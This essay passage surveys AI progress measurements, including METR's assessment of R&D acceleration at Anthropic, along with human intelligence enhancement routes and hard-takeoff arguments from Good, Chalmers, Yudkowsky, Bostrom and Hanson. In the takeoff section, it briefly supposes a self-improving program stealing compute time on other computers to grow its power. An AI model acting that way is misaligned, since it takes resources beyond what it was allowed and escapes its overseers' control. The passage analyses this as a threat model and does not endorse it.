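| February 2024 to April 2025 | 6 | 2.9 points | 68 days | 16 points a year |
| April to November 2025 | 5 | 2.0 points | 45 days | 16 points a year |

When the speed of progress doubled, the steps shrank by almost half and the stages by nearly three-quarters. Faster progress therefore came with more intermediates, whereas it would produce fewer if new systems arrived on a fixed schedule. In the third period, the speed barely changed, but the steps and stages shrank again.

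The first row is the least reliable because it has only three steps and Epoch's interval for the Megatron model runs from 94 to 127. Starting six weeks later, with GPT-3.5, would halve the early speed to about 4 points a year, but the average step would still be 4 points and the average stage almost a year, both well above the later figures.

Frequent releases can also make progress look faster than it is. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) checks for this by filling in the days between releases with a smooth line, and the main result holds. Progress accelerated on three of its four measures. The best description was one line for ordinary models and another, two to three times as steep, for reasoning models, which write out long chains of working before they answer. Reasoning models also brought a one-off jump. All three measures lean towards programming and mathematics,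 where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, a set of unusual machine-learning tasks with only five attempts allowed, showed no acceleration.

A change in how companies make models probably explains much of the shorter wait between leaders. In pretraining, a model first learns to predict text from an enormous collection. Reinforcement learning then rewards it for successful answers. A company can repeat reinforcement learning on the same pretrained model without paying for pretraining again. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which were about equally good at predicting text but had capability scores of 127 and 149. The o1 models came out between those two. In Ord's terms, companies had found a cycle with a shorter generation time. Competition must have helped too, since three companies shared the lead in 2024.

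### METR's assessment of Anthropic

Progress seems to have sped up again since late 2025, and AI itself may be the main cause. The most detailed outside evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the assessment's design and main figures. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had a small team at Anthropic, equivalent to roughly two and a half full-time staff. The team interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, though Anthropic let the team use its models for free for the work.

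Anthropic keeps its own version of the ECI, which includes models it has not released. METR estimates that scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to do the analysis gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Overall, METR thinks Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, at least on well-specified tasks, but would not be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3.

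When METR included models from all developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its rivals do. The 1.4 figure is arguably more relevant to the number of intermediates between humans and superintelligence, because the most capable model can come from any company.

METR guesses that AI is responsible for about 80 per cent of the current acceleration, but outsiders cannot check its reasons because Anthropic redacted more than half of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the change. METR also thinks that causes other than AI mattered more in late 2025. The 80 per cent figure is therefore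 an informed judgement by people who saw the data, and is considerably weaker evidence than the measured speed-up.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that a doubling of the pace of progress implies a much larger increase in researchers' productivity. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Part of the progress comes from growth in computing power, which has not sped up, so better algorithms must be arriving perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding them takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, output grows with the square root of labour, so a two- to threefold gain requires four to nine times as much labour. Cotra raises this to about ten because the easy discoveries run out sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelve times.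 If Cotra is right, an AI that makes researchers ten times as productive shortens the stages by only about half, provided the steps stay the same size.

The assessment led several forecasters to expect superintelligence sooner, and a rough calculation shows why. Claude 3 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro have scores on both the Lab's scale and the ECI, so scores on one can be roughly converted to the other. Top performers would score about 179 on the ECI, 25 points above Gemini 3 Pro. If models gain 16 points a year, they would reach that score by about June 2027, which is within the Lab's interval. At 1.4 times that rate, they would reach it around the end of 2026. Anthropic's models have recently gained about 29 points a year, and progress at that rate from Gemini 3 Pro's score would have reached 179 in September 2026.

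### One large step in 2026

Anthropic's record since October 2025 contains at least one very large step, Claude Mythos Preview. *Over eight months of progress in two* analyses that model, and its title gives the size of the jump. At the earlier rate of about 15 points a year, eight months of progress would be about 10 points, more than three times the average step between generalist and expert.

The jump may not be typical. Mythos seems to belong to a new class of Anthropic models, larger than the Opus class, and the analysis gives a speculative estimate of about 10²⁷ arithmetic operations for its training. That would match the industry's long-run trend but may have been above Anthropic's own. If so, later models would go back to improving by smaller steps. It is also possible, according to the analysis, that Anthropic tunes its models to the benchmarks it uses internally, which would make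 the jump look larger than it was.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks METR's chart rules out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, because the unreleased models also lie above the old trend. One could argue for such a jump from the public models alone. dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, a post on LessWrong, finds that a jump at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times as steep as before also fits the chart well. If so, one step was larger and the stages after it were shorter.

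Unreleased models also complicate the count. Two in METR's chart have the same dates as public models and differ from them by only 1.6 or 1.7 points, about three weeks of progress at the current rate. The post's author thinks they are other versions of the same pretrained models. If every such version counted, Anthropic's staff would see more and smaller steps than the public does.

### OpenAI's pretraining record

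Pretraining followed a different pattern over the same years. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports how well OpenAI's models predict text before any reinforcement learning, measured by log-perplexity, also called pretraining loss. A lower loss means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses the results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast. Under the usual scaling laws, which relate loss to computing power, the decline should have slowed.

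Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) observes that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had almost the same loss despite being released nearly three years apart. Their ECI scores were 125.80 and 152.03, and 12 models from three companies set new records between the two releases. Counting OpenAI's levels of pretraining would give roughly one stage in that time. The post also describes a huge leap from GPT-5.2 to GPT-6.2 within about a year.

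However, loss is a poor guide to overall ability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) published Anthropic's own loss curve in reply and pointed out that loss leaves out everything a model learns from reinforcement learning. The ECI shows no break like the one in OpenAI's loss. METR's tentative explanation is that models differ in how much they gain from writing longer answers, which affects benchmark scores but not loss (summarised in Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). Toby Ord suspects that the loss curve's shape is an artefact of measurement, and OpenAI concedes that its sample of code is small.

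Even if the break is real, AI may not have caused it. gw (*gw's Shortform*, 2026) argues that OpenAI had failed to scale up its pretraining for two years, fixed the problem in early 2026 and then applied two years of ordinary human research all at once. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, described the company's model at the time in similar terms. Go programs also stalled and then improved in a few large steps. If gw is right, OpenAI's recent steps are large because of a backlog and should shrink once the company has worked through it.

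## Enhanced humans as a stage before superintelligence

People, as well as programs, could be intermediate intelligences if someone found a way to make them much more capable. The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge discussed this as "intelligence amplification" in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). He expected humanity to have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years. He thought amplifying people would probably be easier than building AI from nothing, because evolution has already solved the hardest design problems in the brain.

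Vinge's idea of amplification was broad enough to include better access to information and people working with computers. He suggested letting human–computer teams enter chess tournaments. Such teams were the strongest players for a while, but the programs improved until a human partner added little. A human–computer team is a separate intermediate intelligence only while the person still contributes something.

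The inventor Ray Kurzweil expects humans and AI to merge. In *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he predicts human-level AI by 2029 and a "singularity" in 2045. Microscopic robots in the brain's blood vessels would connect neurons to outside computers, and the artificial part of each mind would grow until it did nearly all the thinking. The sixteen years between those dates would be a soft takeoff, and the same people would live through all of it. Someone upgraded every year would count as one intermediate intelligence, or as sixteen if each version is counted separately.

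Bostrom examines three routes to greater intelligence that start from the human brain: changing its biology, connecting it to a computer, and copying it into one. They differ greatly in how much they could raise intelligence and how long they would take.

### Choosing among embryos

In IVF (in vitro fertilisation), doctors fertilise eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Before the transfer, a clinic can take a few cells from each embryo and read its DNA. It can then add up the tiny effects of thousands of genetic variants to get a polygenic score, which predicts a trait such as height or IQ. Embryo selection means transferring the embryo with the best score.

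*Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement* (2014), by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, estimates how much embryo selection could raise IQ. According to *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016), its main result is that choosing the best of ten embryos adds 11.5 IQ points on average compared with picking one at random. Shulman and Bostrom simulated ten million couples and assumed a standard deviation (typical spread) of 7.5 points among one couple's embryos, which is near the low end of the usual range of 7 to 11.

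The highest of ten random draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. With a standard deviation of 7.5 points, selecting from ten embryos therefore gives an average gain of 11.5 points. With 100 embryos, the highest is on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean and the gain is 18.8 points, so ten times as many embryos add only about 7 points.

This arithmetic assumes that the test ranks the embryos perfectly and that the best embryo survives to birth. With a real test, the gain is multiplied by the correlation between the predictions and the true differences, so a correlation of 0.5 halves the gain.

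Repeating the selection over several generations could add far more. Shulman and Bostrom describe a way to do this without waiting for children to grow up, called iterated embryo selection:

1. Read the DNA of a number of embryos and select the best.
2. Take stem cells from them and turn these into sperm and eggs, in six months or less.
3. Combine the new sperm and eggs to make more embryos.
4. Repeat until large changes have accumulated.

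If every round added 11.5 points, ten rounds would add 115. The actual gain should be lower, because selection uses up some of the variation it depends on. Ten rounds would take about 250 years with ordinary generations of 25 years, but at most five years in the laboratory. The children would be less closely related to their parents than usual, and avoiding inbreeding would require either a large pool of donors or devoting some of the selection to that purpose.

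Some advocates want gains of this size. *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods* sets a target of many people seven standard deviations above the mean, or 105 points above average on the usual IQ scale. About one person in 10¹² would reach that level by chance. Nobody knows whether genetic effects would still add up so far outside the range of people who have ever lived.

Even people like this might not be superintelligent. *Superintelligence* raises the possibility of a population whose average member is smarter than anyone in history, according to *SRG 4*, a reading group's summary of the chapter. But *A Visualization of Nick Bostrom's Superintelligence* describes the likely result of biological enhancement as only a weak form of superintelligence. A participant in the reading group points out that a person far smarter than the mathematician John von Neumann might master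 any field, but would not have the time or memory to master all of them. Enhanced people would then be intermediates, more capable than any living human but less capable than an AI that is best at nearly everything.

### What embryo selection and editing can do now

Parents can already buy the simplest form of enhancement, embryo selection. Ishii (2026) writes in *Precautions for polygenic embryo selection* that clinics offer tests to help parents choose embryos deemed "intelligent", though the clinical uncertainty is still substantial. According to a comment on *The practical guide to superbabies*, the company Herasight includes IQ in its standard $50,000 service but not in a cheaper one that covers only health.

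The gains are much smaller than 11.5 points. *Screening Human Embryos for Polygenic Traits Has Limited Utility* (Karavani, Zuk and colleagues, 2019) estimates an expected gain of about 2.5 IQ points over the average embryo. *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection* calculates a gain of about 6 points for the best of ten embryos, and reports that one person's score typically differs by 8 points between two tests taken a month apart.

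Embryo losses during IVF reduce the benefit further. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, a cost-benefit analysis using data from 2016 and 2017, estimated that choosing from ten embryos with the best predictor of the time would add about 3 IQ points. IVF patients typically have about five embryos, and the best one may not survive freezing or may fail to implant. Using records from two groups of patients, the analysis found gains of only 0.39 and 0.68 points. Predictors have improved since then, but patients still lose embryos.

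Results from real families show that an average gain is a poor guide to what any one couple would get. In the 2019 study, researchers checked whether a genetic test would have picked the tallest sibling in 28 families with grown children. *Why screening DNA for 'designer babies' probably won't work*, in Science News, reports that the test picked correctly in seven families. In five others, the chosen sibling was shorter than the family average.

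Gene editing changes an embryo's DNA directly, so the gain does not depend on how many embryos a couple has. The first children born from edited embryos, in China in 2018, had changes to one gene that were meant to protect them from HIV. Intelligence depends on thousands of variants, each with a small effect. A polygenic score needs only variants that predict IQ, but an editor has to know which variants cause the difference. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* says that every edit risks damaging the cell and that the technique did not yet scale beyond a few edits. *Embryo editing for intelligence*, a companion set of notes, now warns that 2025 work on editing many variants at once has made it outdated. That work examines what such editing might achieve and does not report any children who have had it.

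Iterated selection is also still a proposal, mainly because making sperm and eggs from human stem cells remains difficult. *Embryo Selection For Intelligence* estimated that the method would take more than ten years, and possibly decades. So the only genetic enhancement on sale in 2026 produces people well within today's human range, and arguably no intermediate intelligences.

### Changing adult brains

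Enhancing adults with an implant or drug would avoid the wait for a child to grow up. Existing implants restore lost abilities. Neuralink's device, for example, reads signals from about a thousand electrodes and lets paralysed people move a cursor by thinking. This helps them greatly, but other people can already move a cursor by hand.

Bostrom doubts that implants will ever produce superintelligence. Surgery carries serious health risks, and eyes, ears and hands already move information in and out of the brain so well that it would be hard for an implant to do better. The brain probably has other bottlenecks, so a faster connection would not make it think faster. He also thinks people could not download knowledge from one another, because each brain represents concepts in its own way. If he is right, almost all the growth of Kurzweil's merged minds would come from the computers, and the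 human part would contribute less and less, as it did in chess.

*FAQ*, a 2026 article about whether AI will arrive too soon for genetic enhancement to matter, gives the most detailed recent comparison of adult and genetic methods. It was written by someone who works on genetic enhancement and openly argues for one side, but its case against quick results in adults is persuasive. Geneticists can learn from the DNA and test scores of people already alive, whereas a researcher who tries something new on one adult brain may wait a year for a single result. Animal experiments help little because there is no good way to translate animal intelligence into human intelligence. Adult brains have also lost much of the flexibility of children's brains, and even a successful treatment might take months or years to show an effect, while the patient learned to think in new ways.

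The article suggests that each tenfold increase in the number of an implant's electrodes could take several years of research, and that several such increases might be necessary. It says adult enhancement will probably take decades without a project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. In a discussion of *HIA and X-risk part 2* (HIA stands for human intelligence amplification), the same author concedes that implants or signalling molecules could in theory be much faster than genetic methods.

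### Emulated people

Whole brain emulation would start from one particular person. Bostrom outlines the procedure in *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, published in The Conversation. Technicians would preserve a brain, cut it into thin slices and photograph them under an array of microscopes. Software would map the connections between neurons and combine the map with models of how each type of neuron behaves. A powerful computer would then run the combined model.

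According to *Superintelligence Reading Group 3*, Bostrom thinks brain emulation requires very advanced technology but no deep new theory, and he expects the pieces to be within reach very roughly by the middle of the century. The physicist Richard Jones, however, argues that an emulation would have to simulate individual molecules, which he considers infeasible. When Bostrom and a colleague asked which approaches might contribute most to human-level AI, 46 per cent of participants at conferences on general AI included emulation, but none of the respondents from a list of the 100 most cited AI researchers did.

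A perfect emulation would be no smarter than the original person, but it could run faster, and its owner could copy it. At 100 times human speed, it would do a century's thinking in a year. A thousand copies of one good researcher would need no childhood or training. The first successful emulation could therefore become a large, fast workforce as quickly as its owner could obtain the computers.

Which technology arrives last affects how abrupt the transition to brain emulations would be. If scanning and modelling are ready while computers are still weak, the first emulations will run slowly and speed up as hardware improves, giving a series of intermediate intelligences. If the computers are ready first, the first working emulation might run at high speed in many copies almost immediately.

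The emulation stage may never happen, however. Bostrom expects emulation research to yield ideas for brain-inspired AI first, then crude, distorted copies of human minds, and only later faithful ones. Research meant to create emulated humans could therefore start an AI takeoff instead.

### When a programme would have to start

Suppose that enhanced adults appear *L* years after a programme begins and that takeoff lasts *D* years. For them to appear before takeoff ends, the programme must begin at least *L* − *D* years before human-level AI arrives. A commenter on *New cause area*, an article proposing work on human enhancement, estimates that a child born today would need 20 to 25 years to become an active researcher. The *FAQ* gives 15 to 20 years for growing up. If *L* is 25 and *D* is 2, the programme must begin at least 23 years before human-level AI arrives.

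Nobody knows when that will be, so a programme starting today may be too late, and the chance of that depends on takeoff speed. The *FAQ* illustrates its argument with a constant yearly chance of AI arriving, either 5 per cent or a very aggressive 10 per cent. It uses a demanding definition of AI, a system able to take over the world soon after its creation. The table applies the same two rates to human-level AI and gives the chance that it arrives late enough for a programme with *L* = 25 that starts now.

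| Length of takeoff | Latest start before human-level AI | Chance of being in time at 5% a year | Chance of being in time at 10% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 23 years | 31% | 9% |
| 10 years | 15 years | 46% | 21% |
| 20 years | 5 years | 77% | 59% |

A slower takeoff makes an enhanced human stage far more likely. If takeoff lasts longer than 25 years, people could begin the enhancement programme after human-level AI exists, and the first enhanced generation could still grow up before superintelligence. A century-long takeoff, which Bostrom would call slow, would allow about four generations of enhanced people, each able to improve the methods for the next. In a two-year takeoff, enhanced people could contribute only if they were already growing up when it began.

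These odds are generous, because they count people who reach adulthood on the last day of takeoff. If the enhanced researchers need ten years to do anything useful and takeoff lasts two years, the programme has to start 33 years before human-level AI. Iterated selection would need more time for laboratory research and the rounds of selection.

| Route | Before the first success | From success to capable adults | Likely gain |
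|---|---|---|---|
| Simple embryo selection | already available | 20 to 25 years | a few IQ points |
| Iterated selection | over 10 years, perhaps decades | up to 5 years of selection, then 20 to 25 | very large in theory |
| Editing many genes | unknown | 20 to 25 years | very large in theory |
| Implants and drugs for adults | probably decades | months to years | unknown |
| Emulation | very roughly mid-century | possibly months | speed and number of copies |

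Emulation does best in the third column. If assembling a workforce of emulations took one year after the first success, that success could come a year after human-level AI and the workforce would still be ready by the end of a two-year takeoff. At 100 times human speed, each emulation would have eight years to think in the last month alone. But the research before the first success could take longer than any of the genetic routes, as the *FAQ* predicts. AI systems could also use the same fast computers.

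The *FAQ* concedes that genetic enhancement would be almost useless if AI came within 15 years, but defends the work because AI might come later. If enhancement eventually made the world safe, achieving this in 40 years instead of 50 would prevent disaster in every case where AI would have arrived between those dates. If AI has a 5 per cent chance of arriving each year, the probability that it arrives in that decade is 0.95⁴⁰ − 0.95⁵⁰, or about 5 per cent. With a 10 per cent annual chance, the probability is about 1 per cent. These figures assume that enhancement would certainly work and that AI arriving earlier would certainly be fatal, so they are upper limits on the benefit of a ten-year acceleration.

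### Requiring people to keep up with AI

In *The Maximally Distributed Intelligence Explosion* (2014), Cortese proposes making human enhancement part of the takeoff. An AI would improve itself in increments. After each one, it would have to design a test comparing its intelligence with people's, then find a way to raise human intelligence to the same level, using biotechnology, implants or other means, before starting the next increment. Everyone would eventually be superintelligent by today's standards, without anyone ever being superintelligent relative to the rest.

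This would guarantee one enhanced human stage for each AI stage. It would also tie the speed of takeoff to the speed at which people can change. The fast takeoff in the opening section's example had five intermediates and lasted a year. Five human upgrades alone would take five years if each took a year, or about 125 years if each required raising a new generation.

Cortese recognises that an AI can change itself by rewriting a file, whereas people need a physical way to alter neurons. Changing too many connections at once might also destroy a person's sense of being the same individual. He therefore proposes gradual uploading, in which simulated parts replace the brain's components one at a time. People would then be software too and could change almost as easily as AI. His proposal requires technology at least as difficult as emulation.

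Competition is a more serious problem. A developer who skipped the human step in the example would finish its six two-month increments in a year. A rival following Cortese's rule would complete its first increment in two months and then spend twelve months upgrading people, so the other developer would finish before the rival began its second increment. Cortese discusses international law as another way to control self-improving AI, but concedes that whoever built such a system first might become powerful enough to escape punishment. He suggests surveillance to catch developers before they succeed. His own rule would need the same enforcement in every country.

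Cortese's scheme also requires a goal that survives repeated self-modification, because the AI must keep treating human enhancement as a necessary step each time it rewrites itself. Yet Cortese presents the scheme as a way around the problem of designing such goals.

### Delaying AI so that enhancement comes first

Stopping AI development for long enough would remove the race. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, both of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, call for this in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Why would making humans smarter help?*, on the book's website, argues for enhancing people in the meantime so that they can solve alignment, the problem of giving AI goals that are safe for people. Yudkowsky and Soares believe the problem is solvable but too hard for present researchers, who cannot reliably tell a real solution from one that only seems right. People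 one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann might notice their own errors well enough to do so. They would also start with human emotions and motives, which nobody knows how to give an AI.

The website says such people would need years or decades, and that AI companies would have to shut down first. If human-level AI would otherwise arrive in five years and takeoff would last two, then by the lead-time formula, a programme with a lead time (*L*) of 25 years would need an 18-year delay for its first adults to appear before takeoff ends. Giving them a decade to work would require a 28-year delay. Every year saved on enhancement shortens the necessary delay by a year, which is why the *FAQ* treats a year saved and a year of delay as equally valuable.

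*HIA and X-risk part 1* (2025), which has the same author as the *FAQ*, adds that enhancement might make a delay easier to maintain. Millions of exceptionally clever people could supply many of the cures and inventions that AI companies promise, leaving less reason to take risks with AI. This probably overestimates how willing people would be to accept a substitute. Companies also want AI because they expect it to be cheap, tireless and available soon. Enhanced people would be none of these, and an enhanced child might not become a great scientist until 2050.

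*HIA and X-risk part 2*, by the same author, collects the objections. The main one is that cleverer people might speed up AI research more than they speed up efforts to control it. Talent greatly helps research that depends on difficult new ideas, while regulation depends more on explaining the danger to legislators and voters, most of whom would not be enhanced, and on giving them time to respond. AI companies could also use their money to recruit enhanced people, and a government that saw a rival enhancing its population might hurry its own AI projects. Part of the first article's answer is that cleverer researchers would see the danger sooner and refuse to build AI, but this is hard to rely on because many clever people are already building it.

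Bostrom accepts that enhancement would bring machine superintelligence sooner, because smarter people would make faster progress in computer science. He still favors enhancement on balance, because more competent people would then be in charge of the transition. Whether that benefit is worth the lost time depends on how much sooner superintelligence arrives. For example, the first enhanced adults might be due one year before the end of a two-year takeoff. If their older colleagues' work brought human-level AI forward by two years, superintelligence would arrive a year before they did.

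## One program that improves itself: the hard takeoff

Enhanced people take decades to grow up, whereas a programmer can change a program in minutes, and a capable enough program might make the changes itself. The statistician I. J. Good saw early where this could lead. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Spelled out, his argument has four steps:

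1. Designing machines is an intellectual activity.
2. An ultraintelligent machine would therefore be better at it than people are.
3. If people designed the ultraintelligent machine, it could design a machine more intelligent than itself.
4. That machine could design a better one in turn, and so on, in what Good called an "intelligence explosion".

Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be "the last invention that man need ever make". He described a series of machines, so his argument does not imply a single leap to superintelligence. He did not specify how many machines the series would contain or how long each would take to build.

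### Chalmers's three levels

The philosopher David Chalmers, in *The Singularity* (2010), restates the argument with three levels of machine intelligence.

| Level | Definition | When Chalmers expects it |
|---|---|---|
| AI | at least as intelligent as an average human | within centuries |
| AI+ | more intelligent than the most intelligent human | within decades of AI |
| AI++ | as far above the most intelligent human as that person is above a mouse | within decades of AI+ |

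Obstacles such as a disaster or a decision to stop could prevent any of these transitions. AI leads to AI+ if the method that produced the AI is "extendible", meaning easy to improve. Almost every computer program is extendible, but brain emulation is not, because a more accurate copy of a brain is no cleverer than the original.

Chalmers uses a more exact version of Good's reasoning to argue that AI+ leads to AI++. He takes the difference in intelligence between the first AI+ and its creator as a unit, and argues that each machine can build a successor at least one unit more intelligent. This relies on his proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. The thesis only needs to hold until machines reach superintelligence, for example for 100 steps if 100 units are enough.

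Suppose, using two of Chalmers's illustrative figures, that each machine is 10 per cent more intelligent than its designer and that superintelligence means 100 times human intelligence. If the series starts with a human-level machine, the 49th successor is the first superintelligence, which leaves 48 intermediates. If each successor takes two years to design, the series lasts 98 years. If the first takes two years but each successor works twice as fast as its designer, the series lasts just under four years and still has 48 intermediates. In the fast version, the 27th successor and all later ones would each take less than a second to design, and Chalmers accepts that physics would stop such a process at some point.

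He thinks the most promising way to resist the argument is to deny the proportionality thesis. A 10 per cent gain in intelligence might lead to a further gain of only 5 per cent, then 2.5 per cent, and so on. Together, those gains would never raise intelligence more than about 21 per cent above the starting level. The series of machines could then continue forever, each better than the last, without reaching superintelligence.

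This argument doesn't require a hard takeoff. Chalmers thinks "within years" is a reasonable guess for each of the last two transitions, but he commits only to decades.

### Why Yudkowsky expects a short interval

Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. His example is the first nuclear reactor, which physicists started in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron led to an average of 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes. It was that slow only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If prompt neutrons, those released immediately, had been enough on their own to reach 1.0006, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second. The speed of a chain reaction therefore depends on how much each round produces and how long a round takes. In AI research, the length of a round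 is Ord's generation time.

If the return on self-improvement is below one, progress slows to a stop. If it is slightly above one, AI grows steadily, much as the world economy does. Yudkowsky expects a return well above one, with very short rounds of self-improvement.

His main reason is that a program could rewrite its own algorithms, then use the better algorithms to look for the next improvement. Farming, science and computers made people richer and better informed, but nobody could use those gains to get faster neurons or a better-designed brain.

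The program would also do best to choose quick improvements. Yudkowsky points out that a 1.001-fold gain in an hour is worth far more than a 100-fold gain in a year, as long as the program can use each gain to make the next. Compounded hourly for a year, the smaller gain multiplies ability about 6,300 times. At that rate, a thousandfold rise would take 288 days and about 6,900 versions of the program. This would be a hard takeoff with thousands of intermediate systems, each of which was the most capable for an hour.

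A program that had exhausted the easy changes to its own code could also keep improving by renting or stealing time on many more existing computers, without waiting for new chip factories. The extra hardware would increase the benefit of each later improvement to the code. Yudkowsky sees plenty of room above human level, since most people cannot multiply two three-digit numbers in their heads. He knows of no reason why intelligence should suddenly become harder to increase just after it matches ours.

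His evidence that the returns are large comes from human evolution. A human brain is only about four times the size of a chimpanzee's, and he attributes most of the difference in ability to better algorithms. Evolution also did not slow down. It did not take ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to modern humans as from the ape-like *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*.

Yudkowsky also argues from brain size. The human brain uses about 20 per cent of the body's energy. If extra thinking had brought little benefit, a more efficient design would have let our ancestors' brains shrink and save energy. Instead their brains grew, so the benefits of greater intelligence must have kept outweighing the energy it used. Evolution produced these results by blind trial and error, and Yudkowsky expects a program that improves itself deliberately to do much better.

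The argument makes it plausible that a modest change in design can greatly increase ability. It is weaker evidence about speed, partly because, as Christiano replies, evolution was hardly selecting for the abilities that later gave humans their advantage. The chimpanzee–human gap is also a misleading example of takeoff without intermediates. *Australopithecus* and *Homo erectus* were intermediates that each lasted more than a million years, and the gap looks empty today because they died out.

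Yudkowsky expects that a program improving itself without outside help will either get stuck or break through into an intelligence explosion. He thinks only a narrow range of programs would improve slowly and steadily, and that those would still be moving towards the explosion. Current AI progress doesn't test this prediction because it still depends heavily on human researchers.

### Bostrom's equation and two kinds of doubling

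Bostrom puts the same question into one equation in *Superintelligence*:

rate of improvement = optimization power / recalcitrance

Optimization power is the design effort, weighted by skill, that goes into making the system more intelligent. Recalcitrance is how much of that effort each unit of improvement takes. If people supply 100 units of effort a month and each point of ability takes 50 units, ability rises by 2 points a month.

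After Bostrom's crossover, most of the optimization power comes from the AI itself. If its effort is proportional to its ability *I*, and recalcitrance stays constant, the rate of improvement is proportional to ability:

d*I*/d*t* = *cI*

Every doubling then takes the same time. If improvement also becomes easier as ability rises, so that recalcitrance is proportional to 1/*I*, the rate is proportional to ability squared:

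d*I*/d*t* = *cI*²

Each doubling still requires twice as much improvement as the last, but the system now improves four times as fast, so each doubling takes half as long. In the table, the first doubling takes 12 months in both cases.

| Ability reached, compared with the start | Time for this doubling, growth proportional to ability | Time for this doubling, growth proportional to ability squared |
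|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months |
| 4 times | 12 months | 6 months |
| 8 times | 12 months | 3 months |
| 16 times | 12 months | about 6 weeks |
| 1,024 times (tenth doubling) | 12 months | about 17 hours |
| **Total for ten doublings** | **10 years** | **24 months less 17 hours** |

Both paths pass through the same nine levels between the start and the tenth doubling, and differ only in how long they spend at each. Whether the faster path counts as a hard takeoff depends on the choice of starting point. Its last six doublings take about six weeks altogether, so someone who thinks AI reaches human level only after the fourth doubling would call it a hard takeoff.

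In the equations, every tiny gain in ability immediately speeds up the search for the next, but real systems improve in steps. Suppose a new version appears every three months, and the rate of improvement between versions depends only on the ability of the current one. If growth is proportional to ability, the 44th new version is the first to pass 1,024 times the starting level, after 11 years and 43 intermediates. If growth is proportional to ability squared, the 13th new version is the first to pass it, after 39 months and 12 intermediates. In this second case, the last intermediate is about 575 times as capable as the original system, and its successor is about 42,000 times as capable.

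A fixed delay between versions makes the fastest takeoff slower but more abrupt. Ord shows that ability cannot become infinite in a finite time unless the time between versions rapidly approaches zero. A program that must wait three months for each new version can still become superintelligent quickly, but in a few enormous steps.

### Hanson's objection

The economist Robin Hanson disputes that one program could improve so much on its own. He and Yudkowsky argued about this, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published the exchange as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013).

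Hanson thinks progress comes from many small innovations by many groups, each contributing only a tiny part of the total. A single human-level AI would be one more contributor among billions. It would gain far more from other people's discoveries than from changes to its own code, and it would usually profit more from selling a discovery than from keeping it secret. Groups that fell behind could easily catch up by copying. Growth could still become very fast, with the world economy doubling in a month to a year, but no single program would get far ahead of the rest.

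Yudkowsky replies that copying keeps competitors close together, but it doesn't always happen. China's economy grew faster than Australia's because it could import knowledge that others had produced. Chimpanzees could not import human genes, so they fell further behind. He thinks AI projects might be more like species than countries, because they keep their methods secret and their programs work too differently to exchange improvements.

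High returns could also turn a small lead into a large one. In the example where growth is proportional to ability squared, a rival one week behind is at only about 95 times the starting level when the leader reaches 1,024 times. If growth is instead proportional to ability, a one-week lead never puts the leader more than about 1.3 per cent ahead.

The recent record fits Hanson better. From early 2024 to spring 2025, three companies shared the lead, and the best model was overtaken after 68 days on average. Their systems were also similar, since the leading companies all build on the transformer, a type of neural network that Google researchers published in 2017. Yudkowsky conceded in 2013 that chess programmers had progressed faster by sharing code, and that Hanson's scenario was "not completely unthinkable". But returns on self-improvement were modest in 2024 and early 2025, so the recent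 record doesn't show what would happen if they became very large.

The disagreement between Hanson and Yudkowsky affects how many intermediate intelligences exist at once more than how many stages there are. In Hanson's scenario, every stage contains many rival systems of similar ability, while in Yudkowsky's a stage may contain only the current version of one program.

### Whether AI can do AI research in 2026

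Companies already use AI to build AI. The *Technical primer*, published in November 2026 by the British government's AI Security Institute, describes systems that write code, run experiments and sometimes test their own ideas. People still set the priorities and judge which results to pursue, whereas Good's argument requires a system that can do that work too.

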